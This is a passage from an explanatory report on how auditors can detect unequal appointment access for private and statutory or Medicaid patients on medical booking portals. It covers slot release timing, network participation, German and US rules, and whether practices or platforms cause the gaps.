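The German government is also planning rules for booking portals in a bill on health data and digital innovation (GeDIG), which is still before parliament. According to WinFuture, the draft aims for access without discrimination and appointments based on medical need. The national associations of statutory doctors and statutory insurers would set the rules. dts Nachrichtenagentur's *EU kritisiert deutschen Plan zur Arztterminvergabe* (2026) reports that the European Commission sees a possible conflict of interest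 because the doctors' association runs its own booking service.

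## Finding when appointments open to each insurance group

Suppose a private patient can book next Friday at 10 a.m. and a statutory patient cannot. The practice may never open that slot to statutory patients, or it may open it to them on Monday if nobody has taken it by then. In the second case, the statutory patient could get the appointment by checking again on Monday. An auditor who searches only once cannot tell the two cases apart. A rule that opens a slot to one group earlier than to another is a release rule, and an auditor can confirm one only by checking the same slots again.

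A single search can narrow down when slots open to statutory patients. If only private patients can book a slot three days before the appointment, any release to statutory patients must come later than that. The Berlin audit allows a rough version of this check. Of its 159 orthopedic listings, at least 80 offered the private patient a first date within six days, and 38 gave the private patient no advantage. At least 42 listings therefore offered the private patient a date within six days that the statutory patient could not book. If these practices had opened all leftover private slots a week ahead, the statutory patient could have booked those dates too, so they probably had no such rule. They may have opened the slots a day or two ahead, or never. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer acknowledge that their design cannot account for cancellations or later openings.

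### Following the same slots over time

The auditor looks for release rules by repeating the paired test on the same listings, for example every six hours for four weeks. At each visit, the auditor records whether each slot is visible to both profiles, only one, or neither. Changes in a slot's visibility between visits are evidence of when it opens to each insurance group.

| Change between visits | Most likely cause | Other possible causes |
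|---|---|---|
| Private only → both | A release rule, if many slots change at the same lead time | Staff opened the slot by hand, or the earlier statutory query failed |
| Both → neither | A patient booked | The practice withdrew the time, or it is now too late to book online |
| Neither → both | A cancellation or newly opened hours | The portal was showing only some of the free times |
| Private only → neither | A private patient booked | The slot opened to both groups and somebody took it between visits |
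| Neither → private only | A private patient canceled | The practice took the time back from another booking service |
| Both → private only | The practice has filled its quota of statutory patients | The later statutory query failed |

Lead time, the time left until the appointment, helps distinguish a release rule from a one-off decision. If private-only slots on twelve dates each open to statutory patients seven days beforehand, the practice almost certainly has a release rule. If they all open on the same Monday morning, at lead times from two days to three weeks, staff probably opened them by hand.

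Cancellations usually free one slot at a time, while new hours appear in blocks. In Doctolib's *Ihre Fragen aus dem Impfspecial*, a collection of questions from practices that offered COVID-19 vaccinations, one practice had set up calendar columns for two vaccines without online booking and wanted to open them later. An auditor would have seen whole columns of slots go from bookable by neither insurance group to bookable by both.

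Private patients will book many private-only slots before the release date. Suppose an auditor follows 40 such slots. Private patients book 28 more than seven days ahead, 10 open to statutory patients at seven days, and 2 stay private-only until the appointment. The practice has released 10 of the 12 slots that were still free at seven days (83 percent). Dividing by all 40 would give 25 percent and understate how often the practice releases slots that are still free.

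### Estimating the release time from visits every six hours

In this invented example, the auditor visits a listing at midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. Four private-only slots become available to both insurance groups, each seven days before the appointment date.

| Appointment | Last visit when only the private patient saw it | First visit when both saw it | Lead time at release |
|---|---|---|---|
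| Thursday, 10 a.m. | 6 a.m. | Noon | 166 to 172 hours |
| Thursday, 3 p.m. | Noon | 6 p.m. | 165 to 171 hours |
| Tuesday, 5:45 p.m. | Noon | 6 p.m. | 167.75 to 173.75 hours |
| Monday, 12:15 p.m. | Noon | 6 p.m. | 162.25 to 168.25 hours |

Each slot alone gives a six-hour range for the lead time, because the auditor doesn't know when the change happened between the two visits. But if one rule covers all four slots, its lead time must fall within all four ranges, which overlap only from 167.75 to 168.25 hours. That overlap includes seven days (168 hours). It is this narrow because the appointments start at different times of day. If they had all started at 10 a.m., the range would still be six hours wide.

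If the ranges do not overlap, the software may release slots by calendar day. For example, if a practice opens all of a Thursday's remaining slots at 12 a.m. the Thursday before, the 10 a.m. slot opens 178 hours ahead and the 5:45 p.m. slot almost 186 hours ahead. The auditor should then check whether slots open a fixed number of days ahead at the same time of day.

The timing of the visits also limits what an auditor can say about slots that never seem to open to statutory patients. If the last visit is at 6 a.m. and the appointment is at 10 a.m., the practice could still have opened the slot to everyone at 8 a.m. The auditor can accurately call the slot "private-only until at least four hours before the appointment", but "permanently closed to statutory patients" slightly overstates the evidence.

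### Slots that appear and disappear between visits

If the auditor checks the portal every six hours, a slot that stays free for less time than that may never appear in the data. If a cancellation frees a slot at a random time and another patient books it an hour later, the auditor has a one in six chance of seeing it. If the slot stays free for one minute, the chance is about 0.3 percent.

Some slots do disappear that quickly. In *How long do appointments stay available?*, Quispe (2021) asked other developers about American COVID-19 vaccine appointments. Nick Muerdter, whose Vaccine Spotter service collected pharmacies' appointments from the outside, replied that early in the campaign they seemed to vanish in less than a minute, particularly in populated areas. He called this anecdotal and added that they later lasted much longer. Demand for routine dermatology visits is less intense, but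 portals can also fill gaps quickly. *Lithuania's National Digital Health System Architecture, Evolution, and Lessons From a Centralized* reports that the country's booking system automatically notifies waiting patients of earlier openings, which helps to refill canceled appointments. Doctolib advises dentists to switch on a similar waitlist for every visit type. vzbv reports that some patients have complained to German consumer advice centers that the earlier appointments were gone by the time they tried to book them.

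An auditor can miss a release rule when a slot opens to statutory patients and is booked between two checks. Suppose the auditor checks a practice at 6 a.m. and noon. The practice opens a private-only slot to everyone at 10 a.m., and a statutory patient books it at 11. The auditor sees a private-only slot at the first check and no slot at the second, so they wrongly record a private booking. This error is most likely at the busiest practices, where statutory patients are waiting for any slot to open.

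More frequent visits would help but soon become impractical. Checking 400 listings under two profiles for four weeks takes 89,600 queries at six-hour intervals and almost 6.5 million at five-minute intervals. A better plan is to use the six-hourly visits to find the approximate release time, then check every few minutes around that time for the listings where the exact time matters.

### Changes with more than one explanation

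Even frequent visits leave some changes ambiguous, because the auditor can't see the practice's calendar. A slot may disappear from the portal without being booked. Epikur (2023), a German maker of practice software, describes a minimum lead time that determines the first free appointment a patient can see. With a minimum of 24 hours, every unbooked slot disappears 24 hours before it starts. The auditor can recognize this pattern because patients do not all book exactly 24 hours before their appointments.

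Epikur's system also lets a practice confirm each appointment manually. An apparent booking is then only a request, and if the practice declines it, the slot may reappear and look like a cancellation.

The portal may also fail to show a slot that is open. AlgorithmWatch's *Details of the Doctolib contract shed light on hiccups in Berlin's vaccination* reports that during the city's vaccination campaign, Doctolib offered some people appointments weeks or even months later than the next available one, seemingly at random. If this happened to the statutory profile at one visit but not the next, the auditor would record a release that never took place. Control pairs, the repeated queries with identical insurance, show how often open slots go missing like this. The auditor can avoid many of these errors by counting a release only if the slot was private-only on two consecutive visits beforehand,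 but this misses some brief reservations.

### Littlewood's rule and the number of slots to reserve

Airlines have long had to decide how many seats to keep for passengers who pay more but might not come. In 1972, Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC proposed a rule for flights with two fares. The airline should hold back one more seat as long as the chance of selling it at the high fare is greater than the low fare divided by the high fare.

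Suppose a practice has ten slots a day and the fees are again 100 and 50 euros, so the ratio is 0.5. Statutory patients will fill any slots they can get, but private demand varies from day to day.

| Slots held back | Chance that a private patient fills the last one | Average income per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 500 euros |
| 1 | 90% | 540 euros |
| 2 | 70% | 560 euros |
| 3 | 40% | 550 euros |
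| 4 | 15% | 515 euros |

The practice earns the most by holding back two slots. Holding back a third slot would bring in 40 euros on average, less than the 50 euros the practice would earn by giving it to a statutory patient. If the statutory fee were 80 euros, the ratio would be 0.8 and the practice would hold back only one slot.

Appointment booking differs from airline booking in its timing. *An Airline Seat Management Model for a Single Leg Route When Lower* assumes that passengers on lower fares book first, and notes that many airlines enforce this by requiring advance booking for cheap tickets. Patients in both insurance groups look for appointments at any time. Cheap fares also close as the flight approaches, whereas a release rule opens reserved slots to lower-paying patients as the appointment approaches.

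Finding a release time therefore requires extending Littlewood's rule. Suppose private patients book at random, on average one every four days. If two reserved slots are free, the chance that private patients will take both falls to 50 percent about 6.7 days before the appointments. The practice should then open one of them to everybody. If the other is still free, the chance that a private patient will take it falls to 50 percent about 2.8 days before, and the practice should then open it too. This assumes that statutory patients will take an appointment even at short notice.

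A practice that followed this calculation closely would release slots at varying lead times, because the right moment depends on how many slots are left. An auditor looking for a fixed deadline would see irregular releases and might attribute them to staff decisions. A fixed one-week deadline is simpler to set up and would be easier to detect.

The model shows why a practice might want to reserve slots for private patients, but it is no evidence that any practice does so.

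### Medical and practical reasons to hold slots back

Practices may also hold slots back for reasons unrelated to fees, such as keeping time for urgent cases. *Advance Service Reservations with Heterogeneous Customers* (2018) simulates several ways of doing this with appointment data from a large New York hospital system. Urgent patients need a same-day appointment, while regular patients can wait up to 20 days. In one method, urgent patients can use the time reserved for them and any time reserved for less urgent patients. Private patients have much the same advantage when a practice reserves some slots for them and opens the rest to everyone.

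Reserved appointment time is wasted if it goes unused and nobody else can book it. *Evaluating Appointment Postponement in Scheduling Patients at a Diagnostic Clinic* (2019) proposes a system that reserves capacity for hospital inpatients and emergencies and gives unused inpatient capacity to outpatients in the queue. Giving outpatients the unused capacity produced most of the cost savings. The French vaccination campaign had a similar release rule, based on age. According to magamig's blog post *Scraping for a COVID-19 Vaccine*, people outside the priority groups could take appointments that were still empty the day before the vaccination, so that doses weren't thrown away.

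Opening slots late also reduces missed appointments. In the data used by *Online Advance Admission Scheduling for Services with Customer Preferences* (2018), patients' chance of showing up ranged from 27 percent for some appointments made more than two months ahead to 97 percent for same-day visits. In the paper's simulation of 2,032 patient arrivals, an algorithm that reserved some capacity for later requests increased the expected number of patients who showed up by 12.9 percent over a simpler method, even though all patients had the same priority. A practice that favors no insurance group may therefore still benefit from holding slots back.

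These reasons can explain why a slot appears late for everyone, but they don't by themselves explain why a private patient can book it weeks before a statutory patient with the same request. For that, the practice would need to expect some relevant difference between the groups. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer mention possible differences in case complexity, consultation length and patterns of demand, which their audit could not rule out.

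### What software companies tell practices about timing

The clearest documentary evidence that slots can open at different times depending on insurance is a samedi setting that reserves slots for private patients until a deadline, then lets statutory patients book the rest. A practice could produce a similar effect with ordinary settings. samedi's *min. Zeit vs. max. Zeit* explains that staff can set how soon and how far ahead patients can book, and that the settings for a visit type override the general ones. A practice with separate visit types for the two groups could let private patients book up to 90 days ahead and statutory patients only 14.

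An auditor can tell these arrangements apart by checking how far ahead statutory patients see slots. With a 14-day limit, they never see anything beyond two weeks, whereas with a reservation they may see some slots months ahead while others stay open only to private patients until the deadline. The 14-day limit cannot explain most of the Berlin gap, because at the listings that favored the private patient, the statutory patient's first date was 62 days away on average.

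Doctolib's public documents are less explicit. On some empty listings, vzbv's testers saw a notice that further appointments would be released in stages. This is direct evidence of staged release, but the notice did not mention insurance, so it is unclear whether private patients already had access to the next stage.

Doctolib's checklist for dentists recommends making implant consultations, dentures and self-pay services bookable at short notice. Doctolib also advises holding back less lucrative treatments until about a week beforehand. Together, these recommendations amount to a rule that releases appointments according to revenue. A patient who wants a routine treatment might see no openings in a given week until seven days ahead, while someone asking about an implant could book that week earlier. The checklist tells dentists to open all first appointments to all patients, so it does not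 recommend different waits for private and statutory patients who want the same visit. However, an auditor who compared a private patient's implant consultation with a statutory patient's check-up could mistake the revenue rule for an insurance rule.

Some timed releases move slots in the other direction. The 116117 Terminservice, the booking service of Germany's associations of statutory doctors, lets practices set how long before an appointment booking closes. In an example from its instructions, an unbooked slot disappears from the service seven days before the appointment, and the practice can then give it to anyone. A manual from KV Hessen (2019), the association for the state of Hesse, also has a section on automatically releasing unbooked appointments. If the practice offers a returned slot to private patients on a commercial portal, the auditor will see it change from neither to private-only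 at a constant lead time, even though statutory patients had the first chance to book it.

Other private slots may never open to statutory patients. *Factsheet Arzttermine* (2016) argues that doctors who have fulfilled their duties to statutory patients may use 13 further hours a week for other work, including private consultations. An auditor might recognize these hours by a weekly block, such as every Wednesday afternoon, that stays private-only until the appointments begin.

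### The missing study

A brief search of PubMed and the web found no study that followed individual medical slots over time and compared insurance groups. Vaccine Spotter shows that outsiders can collect such a record, but it did not compare appointments by insurance. Doctolib publishes waiting times for France, which The Connexion summarizes in *Patients in France face delays of over five months to see specialists*. The median wait for a cardiologist was 42 days, one day longer than in 2023, and patients obtained 8 percent of cardiology appointments in under 48 hours. These figures can show whether access is getting better or worse, but not when a particular slot opened or to whom. The Berlin team's saved search results cover only one day for each specialty, so they cannot show when slots opened to each group either.

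## Telling unequal access apart from network participation

Doctors do not have to accept every insurance plan. If a dermatologist has no contract with a patient's insurer, a portal that hides the dermatologist's slots from that patient is working correctly, but a paired test would still record a difference. To show that a practice gives one group less access despite accepting both groups' insurance, an auditor also has to find out which plans each clinician accepts.

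### What participation attaches to

Network participation is a clinician's contract to treat members of a particular plan. Many US states pay private companies to run Medicaid plans, an arrangement called managed care. Each plan must keep a network "supported by written agreements", according to *Availability of services* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations.

An audit needs more detail than whether a practice "takes Medicaid". Each contract is with one plan, and it may cover one doctor but not a colleague in the same office, or only one of a doctor's offices. *Evaluating the network adequacy of vision care services for children in Arizona* reports that the state's Medicaid program works with seven managed care organizations in three regions, so callers in that audit named the largest one in each region. Participation can also depend on the service. Some Arizona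 practices that saw children under age three accepted medical insurance but no vision insurance, so the same child might be covered there for an eye infection but not for a routine eye exam.

Participation is therefore a yes-or-no fact about each combination of clinician, location, plan and service. A practice with two doctors, two offices, three plans and two services has 24 such combinations. An auditor who records only "takes Medicaid" could mistake an office without a contract for one that turns Medicaid patients away.

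The question is usually simpler in Germany, because a doctor authorized to treat statutory patients can treat members of every statutory insurer, and private patients can go to almost any doctor. Purely private practices don't have this authorization. The main exception is that doctors need separate approval to bill statutory insurers for some services, such as MRI scans, and without it they can offer the scans only to private patients and self-payers, as taz's *Ungleichheit im Gesundheitssystem* explains. A radiologist authorized to treat statutory patients could therefore still have no MRI slots for them.

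### The argument in four premises

To show that participation does not explain a difference, the auditor has to establish four things:

1. The clinician participates in both patients' plans at this location.
2. Both plans cover this type of visit there.
3. The auditor ran the two queries at the same moment, and they differed only in insurance.
4. The portal showed a slot to one profile and not to the other.

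If all four premises are true, something other than participation produced the difference, because participation is the same for both patients. This conclusion is only as reliable as the weakest premise, and it does not show who made the rule or whether they had a good reason.

### Checking that the clinician participates

The first premise is the hardest to establish because insurers' doctor directories contain many errors. Zocdoc's *The End of Ghost Networks*, a longer account of the company's secret-shopper study, cites a 2023 Senate investigation in which 82 percent of the mental health providers in 12 Medicare Advantage plans (private alternatives to standard Medicare) were unreachable or unavailable. It also cites a New York study that found inaccuracies in 86 percent of the listings from 13 health plans. In Zocdoc's own sample of 1,042 providers, callers could confirm only 80 percent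 of the phone numbers in the federal directory.

Zocdoc offers its own data as the remedy, so it has an interest in these figures. They also don't measure how often a listing is wrong about whether a doctor has a contract with the plan, which is the error an auditor worries about most. A doctor may or may not have a contract, whether or not the listed phone number is correct.

A portal's results for Medicaid patients can include clinicians who are out of network. In June 2026, a Zocdoc page for patients in and around Columbus, Ohio, gave a count of 102 "verified Medicaid doctors". The part of the list shown on the page began with three in-network clinicians, all available by video, followed by more than 30 out-of-network clinicians, most with a next available date. The auditor has to save the network label along with the slot, because a program that treated every visible slot as open to Medicaid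 patients would have counted all of these clinicians as participating.

Another option is to ask the practice. For *Access to Primary Care Appointments Following 2014 Insurance Expansions*, Rhodes, Basseyn and colleagues (2017) first surveyed primary care offices in ten states by phone, without posing as patients, to find out which plans they accepted. Simulated patients then called and named a plan that the office had said it took. In the first round, during the winter of 2012–13, 84.7 percent of privately insured callers and 57.9 percent of Medicaid callers got an appointment. In 2014, the shares were 85.8 and 67.6 percent.

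The offices' reported participation can't explain the remaining gap of 18 percentage points. Some offices may have accepted Medicaid but taken no new Medicaid patients. In 2014, the median wait was 6 days for private callers and 7 for Medicaid callers, so the two groups differed mainly in whether they got an appointment. The study is old and covered only phone bookings, but a portal auditor could use the same two steps.

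### Why one shared slot is strong evidence

The easiest way to check whether a clinician participates in a network is often to use data the audit has already collected. A contract covers a clinician at a location, not individual appointment times. If a Medicaid patient isn't offered a Tuesday morning slot but can book the same clinician in network at another time, for the same visit type and at the same location, then the clinician participates and something else must explain the missing slot.

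Finding an in-network slot for the Medicaid patient is much stronger evidence about whether a clinician participates than finding none. Suppose a directory lists 1,000 clinicians as participating and is right about 800 of them. The portal shows the patient at least one in-network slot with 70 percent of those who participate (560) and, through labeling errors, with 2 percent of those who don't (4). If the auditor finds a slot, the clinician participates in 560 of 564 cases, or more than 99 percent. If the auditor finds none, the clinician could be any of 240 who participate or 196 who don't, so the chance of participation is 55 percent.

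There are three ways in which a shared slot can mislead:

- The contract may start or end between the two dates. If the patients share slots in December but only the commercial patient sees any in January, the Medicaid contract may end with the year. Shared slots both before and after the missing one make this unlikely.
- The slots may belong to different clinicians. At a listing for a whole practice, the early appointments may all be with a colleague who takes only private patients.
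- The shared slot may not be covered. A self-pay appointment shown to a statutory patient is no evidence that the doctor is authorized to treat statutory patients.

At the 283 Berlin listings with an earlier date for the private patient, the statutory patient could still book a later one, probably with the same doctor because the researchers listed doctors separately. If statutory insurance covered the later appointment, a lack of authorization can't explain the delay. Something other than network participation therefore probably explains most of the Berlin gap in waiting times.

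The same can't be said of the 262 listings across four specialties where only the private patient found a slot. To sort these, an auditor would need evidence from outside the portal, such as the register of doctors authorized to treat statutory patients.

### Referrals, closed panels and budgets

Even when a clinician participates in both plans, one plan may set conditions on the visit. Medicare Advantage plans may require a referral before most specialist visits, according to FindLaw's copy of the federal rules. If the portal asks about a referral and the auditor answers "no", slots may disappear only under that plan.

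The auditor can avoid this problem by choosing a visit that needs no referral. A gynecology check-up is a good choice because both Medicare Advantage and Medicaid managed care plans must give women direct access to an in-network women's health specialist for routine and preventive care. The dates of the available slots also help, because a missing referral would normally block every slot and so doesn't explain why a patient can book on Thursday but not on Tuesday.

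Prior authorization, the insurer's approval before treatment, could explain that. If approval takes five days, a practice might hide slots in the next five days from patients in that plan. All the commercial-only slots would then fall within those five days. A gap of several weeks would need another explanation.

A practice may also participate in a plan but accept no new patients from it. In the American rules, eCFR's *State Responsibilities* (2016) separates the two by requiring states to consider how many participating providers are not accepting new Medicaid patients when they set standards for Medicaid networks. If a clinician refuses new Medicaid patients but still takes new commercial ones, the decision is based on insurance, though it may have a sensible reason, such as keeping enough time for existing Medicaid patients. The auditor can look for a panel closed to new patients by repeating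 the query as an existing patient, and can confirm it by phone.

Limits set by insurers could have a similar effect. A contract might cap the number of patients from one plan, or an insurer might pay less once a doctor has used up a quarterly budget. The practice might then close its slots to those patients partway through the quarter. An auditor can test this by repeating the queries at the start of each quarter and again some weeks later. If the missing slots return and then disappear each quarter, a limit is a plausible cause. The clinician participates in the network throughout, so participation doesn't explain the difference, but the insurer is partly responsible for it.

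### Out-of-date calendars

Closely timed queries and control pairs resolve most doubts about the third and fourth premises. But a portal may also show one patient an older copy of a calendar than it shows the other. The Zocdoc page gives the date of its last availability update but not the hour, so an auditor can't use it to rule this out. Portals usually update old copies automatically, so an old copy is unlikely to explain a slot that only the private patient can book in several tests over two days.

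### Splitting a gap into its parts

Once the auditor has checked participation, it is possible to estimate how much of a gap it explains. Suppose an audit finds 600 listings where a commercial patient can book, and a Medicaid patient can book at 280 of them. The auditor then investigates the other 320, with these invented results:

| Result for the Medicaid patient | Listings | Share of the 600 |
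|---|---|---|
| Can book | 280 | 46.7% |
| Clinician does not participate | 240 | 40.0% |
| Clinician participates but takes no new Medicaid patients | 40 | 6.7% |
| Clinician participates, reason unknown | 40 | 6.7% |

Network participation explains three quarters of the gap (240 of 320 listings). Half of the remaining 80 listings have another known cause.

A Medicaid patient is shut out of 53 percent of the 600 listings open to a commercial patient, and of 22 percent of the 360 where the clinician participates. The unexplained cases are 11 percent of those 360, or 7 percent of all 600. An auditor should report both the 53 percent and the 22 percent, because the first best describes what a Medicaid patient experiences and the second better measures how participating clinicians treat Medicaid patients.

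The split is sensitive to mistakes about participation because the non-participating group is so large. If the auditor phones a random 60 of the 240 practices and finds that 3 do take the plan, the estimated error rate is 5 percent, or about 12 of the 240 listings. But with a sample this small, the true number could be from about 3 to 33. At the upper end, the number of listings not explained by non-participation would rise from 80 to 113. Where the evidence is unclear, adding a row for "participation unknown" is better than guessing.

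Some of the 40 unexplained listings may also be due to chance. If 2.5 percent of control pairs show a slot only in the first query, about 8 of the 320 listings that participate and accept new Medicaid patients would appear closed for no lasting reason, leaving about 32 unexplained.

The table covers only whether each patient can book at all. At the 280 listings where both patients can book, the Medicaid patient may still be offered later dates or fewer slots. Participation explains none of these differences, so the auditor should report them separately. The table also leaves out listings where only the Medicaid patient can book, which might offset part of the gap.

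Low network participation can be the larger problem for patients, even though it is the innocent explanation in an audit. In Arizona, waits for eye care were similar under both types of insurance, but up to 74 percent of practices did not serve children on Medicaid.

### American rules on hours and waits

A difference in slot availability that network participation doesn't explain may still be legal. In the United States, the closest federal rule concerns opening hours. Clinicians in a Medicaid managed care network must offer hours "no less than the hours of operation offered to commercial enrollees", according to the July 2026 text at eCFR. For clinicians who treat only Medicaid patients, the comparison is with the hours offered under traditional Medicaid, where the state pays doctors directly. The plan must monitor its clinicians and take corrective action if they don't comply.

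The rule doesn't mention individual appointments. A practice that sees commercial patients all day and Medicaid patients only in the mornings appears to break it. The wording is much less clear about a practice that sees both groups from nine to five but gives Medicaid patients a first available date four weeks later. An auditor can test for the first pattern by comparing the starting times shown to each profile over several weeks.

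Medicare Advantage plans must similarly ensure that their providers' hours are convenient for members and do not discriminate against Medicare enrollees, according to the January 2025 text of the rule at FindLaw. Both rules apply through the plan's network, which is another reason to establish participation first. A doctor without a contract with a Medicaid plan has no duty under the Medicaid rule to offer that plan's members equal hours.

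The federal government has also set maximum waits for routine appointments under Medicaid managed care. The limit is 15 business days for primary care and for obstetrics and gynecology, and 10 business days for outpatient mental health and addiction treatment, according to eCFR. Each state must choose at least one other service and set its own limit for it. A plan complies if at least 90 percent of the results in an annual secret-shopper survey meet the standard. Video appointments count only if the provider also offers in-person ones.

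These limits will take effect with each state's first contract period that begins on or after July 9, 2027, and the surveys will begin a year later. Mercer's *CMS Medicaid Managed Care Final Rule*, a consultancy's summary, gives the start dates as January to July 2028 for the limits and January to July 2029 for the surveys, depending on the state. A timeline from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, lists both requirements alongside changes made by the 2025 budget law, which suggests that the law left them in place. The eCFR page carries a warning about further amendments, so the details may still change.

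The limits do not require equal waits. A practice would meet the primary care standard if it offered commercially insured patients an appointment the next day and Medicaid patients one in 14 business days, but it would fail if it made both groups wait 20 business days. To measure inequality, the surveyors would have to call each practice again and ask for an appointment with commercial insurance.

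The surveys should still help portal auditors. The surveys must measure how accurately directories list whether a provider is in network and whether the provider accepts new patients, and states must publish the results. From 2029, auditors may therefore have independent estimates of how often directories are wrong about network participation.

### German rules and proposals

German law sets a minimum number of hours that authorized doctors must offer statutory patients. A 2019 reform raised it to 25 hours a week for a doctor with a full authorization. The minimum does not require a doctor to offer statutory and private patients the same dates.

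taz describes a radiology practice where statutory patients could get appointments from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. until the end of September 2026. Since October 1, the practice has reserved everything after 1 p.m. for private patients and self-payers, according to a radiologist who works there and spoke under a pseudonym. An auditor would see shared slots every morning and private-only slots every afternoon. The morning slots would show that the practice is authorized to treat statutory patients, so network participation would not explain the afternoon difference. But if the practice opens five days a week, statutory patients still have 30 hours a week, so the change could be compatible with a 25-hour minimum.

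According to taz, the health ministry considers it a breach of a statutory doctor's duties to influence patients to pay privately for a covered service. That includes making a prompt appointment conditional on booking a self-pay consultation. The regional associations of statutory doctors are responsible for enforcing these duties.

taz also reports that their national body, the KBV, has advised practices that they can cut statutory hours to the required minimum and offer separate private hours. The advice adds that practices can avoid suspicion of influencing patients if the patients book self-pay appointments on a portal on their own initiative. A KBV spokesman said that the newspaper's questions suggested something the organization could not confirm and did not see that way. On a portal, an auditor could record that a statutory patient can come on Friday for 150 euros or in six weeks for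 free. Whether that offer amounts to unlawful influence is a legal question that the screenshot can't answer. The Berlin judgment against Doctolib, which is under appeal, doesn't settle it either, because it concerned a misleading filter.

Several proposals would go further than the current rules. In December 2024, the association of statutory insurers called for a ban on asking patients about their insurance when they book, according to cash-online's *Kassen beklagen Diskriminierung von gesetzlich Versicherten*. In July 2025, Nina Warken, then health minister, said that insurance must make no difference to appointments, according to MOPO's *Kassenpatienten*. She proposed a system in which a general practitioner refers patients to specialists within a set time. Her successor, Carsten Linnemann, expects to present a draft of that system this year, probably in November, according to Rhein-Zeitung's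 *Gesundheit*. A conservative politician from Bavaria has again suggested stopping portals from asking about insurance.

Such a ban would also make portals harder to audit, because a paired test works by changing the answer to that question. Practices might still separate the groups by naming a visit type "private consultation" or by calling patients after they book. An auditor would then have to look for differences after the booking.

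The government's digital health bill (GeDIG), still before parliament, takes a less direct approach. Rhein-Zeitung's *Digitalisierung* reports that the ministry's draft would require booking platforms to follow rules that ensure "even" access for statutory patients, and gives the example of a patient who gets lower priority because of an existing illness. This leaves open whether "even" means equal treatment among statutory patients or equality with private ones. If it covers only equality among statutory patients, a portal could comply and still show private patients earlier dates.

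A recently passed reform of emergency care requires doctors in the statutory insurance system to report appointments to the public appointment services, according to Rhein-Zeitung. Some slots may therefore disappear from commercial portals because practices have set them aside for statutory patients elsewhere. An auditor who looks only at Doctolib could mistake this for reduced access.

### When is a difference unjustified?

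A difference in access raises three separate questions: whether it goes beyond network participation, which is a factual matter; whether it is unlawful, which depends on the rules in force; and whether it is unjustified. The practice that reserves afternoons for private patients may be acting legally, but many people would still call it unfair. When a clinic refuses a poorly paying plan altogether, the difference is one of participation, but it can still leave some patients with nowhere to go.

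vzbv takes the strictest view. It calls allocating appointments by insurance or willingness to pay unethical and wants medically urgent cases to come first. On this view, even a legal and fully disclosed system of private hours is wrong if it lets a healthy private patient go ahead of a sick statutory one.

Doctors have a reasonable argument too, since private patients usually bring in more money and practices have to pay rent and staff. The savings law passed in summer 2026 also ends extra payments for urgent appointments and open consultation hours, so statutory doctors expect to lose income. KBV head Andreas Gassen therefore expects practices to offer more private hours, according to wallstreet-online's *Grüne warnen vor Bezahlschranke für Arzttermine*. He says statutory patients who choose these hours are treated like private patients and pay the bill themselves. He also objects to fixed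 quotas of appointments for the public services, because practices could no longer give those slots to their own patients.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether private hours add to statutory patients' hours or replace them. If a doctor opens on Saturdays for private patients and keeps the same weekday hours for everyone else, statutory patients lose no access, and some may get an earlier slot because private patients have moved to Saturday. At the radiology practice, by contrast, private hours replaced hours that had been open to statutory patients, whose access fell from 12 hours a day to 6.

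A single audit can't distinguish these cases, because both produce private-only slots. An auditor who had recorded the calendar before and after the change could check whether the number of statutory slots fell. No such before-and-after count exists for Germany as a whole. Janosch Dahmen, health spokesman for the Greens in parliament, says the country lacks adequate national data on how common self-pay offers are and whether they displace other appointments.

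## Whether the practice, the platform or a learned model causes the difference

When a doctor treats both private and statutory patients but only private patients can book Friday morning, the practice, the portal or a learned model may be the cause. The practice may have reserved the slot. The portal may have hidden it from statutory patients, or listed the practice so far down that few of them would find it. A learned model may have predicted that a private booking was worth more. The remedy depends on the cause, since a fairer ranking would not open a slot that the practice has reserved.

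Either the practice or the portal has to install a learned model, so the model is a method rather than a third party. It still deserves separate treatment because it can apply a rule that nobody chose.

| Source | What an auditor would expect to see |
|---|---|
| A setting chosen by the practice | Neighboring practices on the same portal differ, and the restriction also appears wherever else the practice takes bookings |
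| The portal's filter or ranking | Many unrelated practices show the same pattern, which begins on the same day and is missing on other portals |
| A learned model | Results also depend on details such as postcode or earlier bookings, and shift without anyone changing a setting |

The Berlin waiting times fit the first row best. More than a third of the listings offered both patients the same date, whereas a portal-wide rule that delayed statutory patients would have affected those listings too. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer also conclude that the inequality comes from Germany's dual insurance system, not the platform, but they had no comparison outside Doctolib to test this.

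In one documented case, Zocdoc's portal caused the difference. The company once switched off booking for patients who said they had Medicare, Medicaid or other federal coverage, except in states where doctors paid a flat subscription, according to a law firm's summary, ArentFox Schiff's *OIG Again Concludes That Online Health Care Provider Marketplace Does Not Violate*. Doctors elsewhere paid per booking, and Zocdoc wanted to avoid breaking the federal law against paying for referrals. It asked the inspector general of the US health department about opening the service to these patients, and HHS OIG's *OIG Advisory Opinion No. 19-04* (2019) raised no objection.

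An auditor would have found booking closed to Medicaid patients across whole states, whatever each doctor preferred. The law firm does not say when the restriction began. If it already applied in some of the 20 cities in the 2018 Zocdoc audit, part of the Medicaid gap in that audit may have come from the portal rather than from doctors' contracts.

### The Berlin ranking analysis

Kreuzenbeck and Angerer also asked whether Doctolib ranks practices lower for treating both groups alike. They reconstructed each listing's exact position in the private patient's search results for gynecology, dermatology, urology, and ear, nose and throat medicine.

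Among the 493 listings with a private appointment, those with later dates tended to appear lower. The paper measures this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. It reports 0.702 in the text and 0.574 in the abstract, and does not explain the difference. Squaring these figures suggests that the private date accounts for about half of the variation in position if the first is correct, or a third if the second is. Both correlations are well below the 1 that sorting purely by date would produce within a specialty.

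Among 175 listings with slots for both patients, those that offered both the same date ranked on average 58 places lower than those that offered the private patient an earlier date (95 percent confidence interval 38 to 78). Doctolib shows 20 listings per page, so the gap is almost three pages.

The size of this gap is uncertain for two reasons. The paper's table of specialties implies that the comparison should include 209 listings, not 175. The paper also doesn't say whether it compared positions within each specialty. Equal dates were more common in gynecology (41 of 87 listings in the two groups) than in urology (10 of 33). If the gynecology results also filled more pages, part of the 58-place gap would be due only to the length of the list.

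### Sorting by date produces the same pattern

A portal that sorted listings only by their earliest date would produce a gap, so a gap of three pages does not by itself show that the portal penalizes practices for treating patients equally. In the invented list below, four practices (A to D) have an earlier date for private patients, and four (E to H) offer all patients the same date. The portal sorts each patient's results by the first date that patient can book.

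| Practice | Private wait (days) | Statutory wait (days) | Place in private search | Place in statutory search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 19 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 31 | 3 | 6 |
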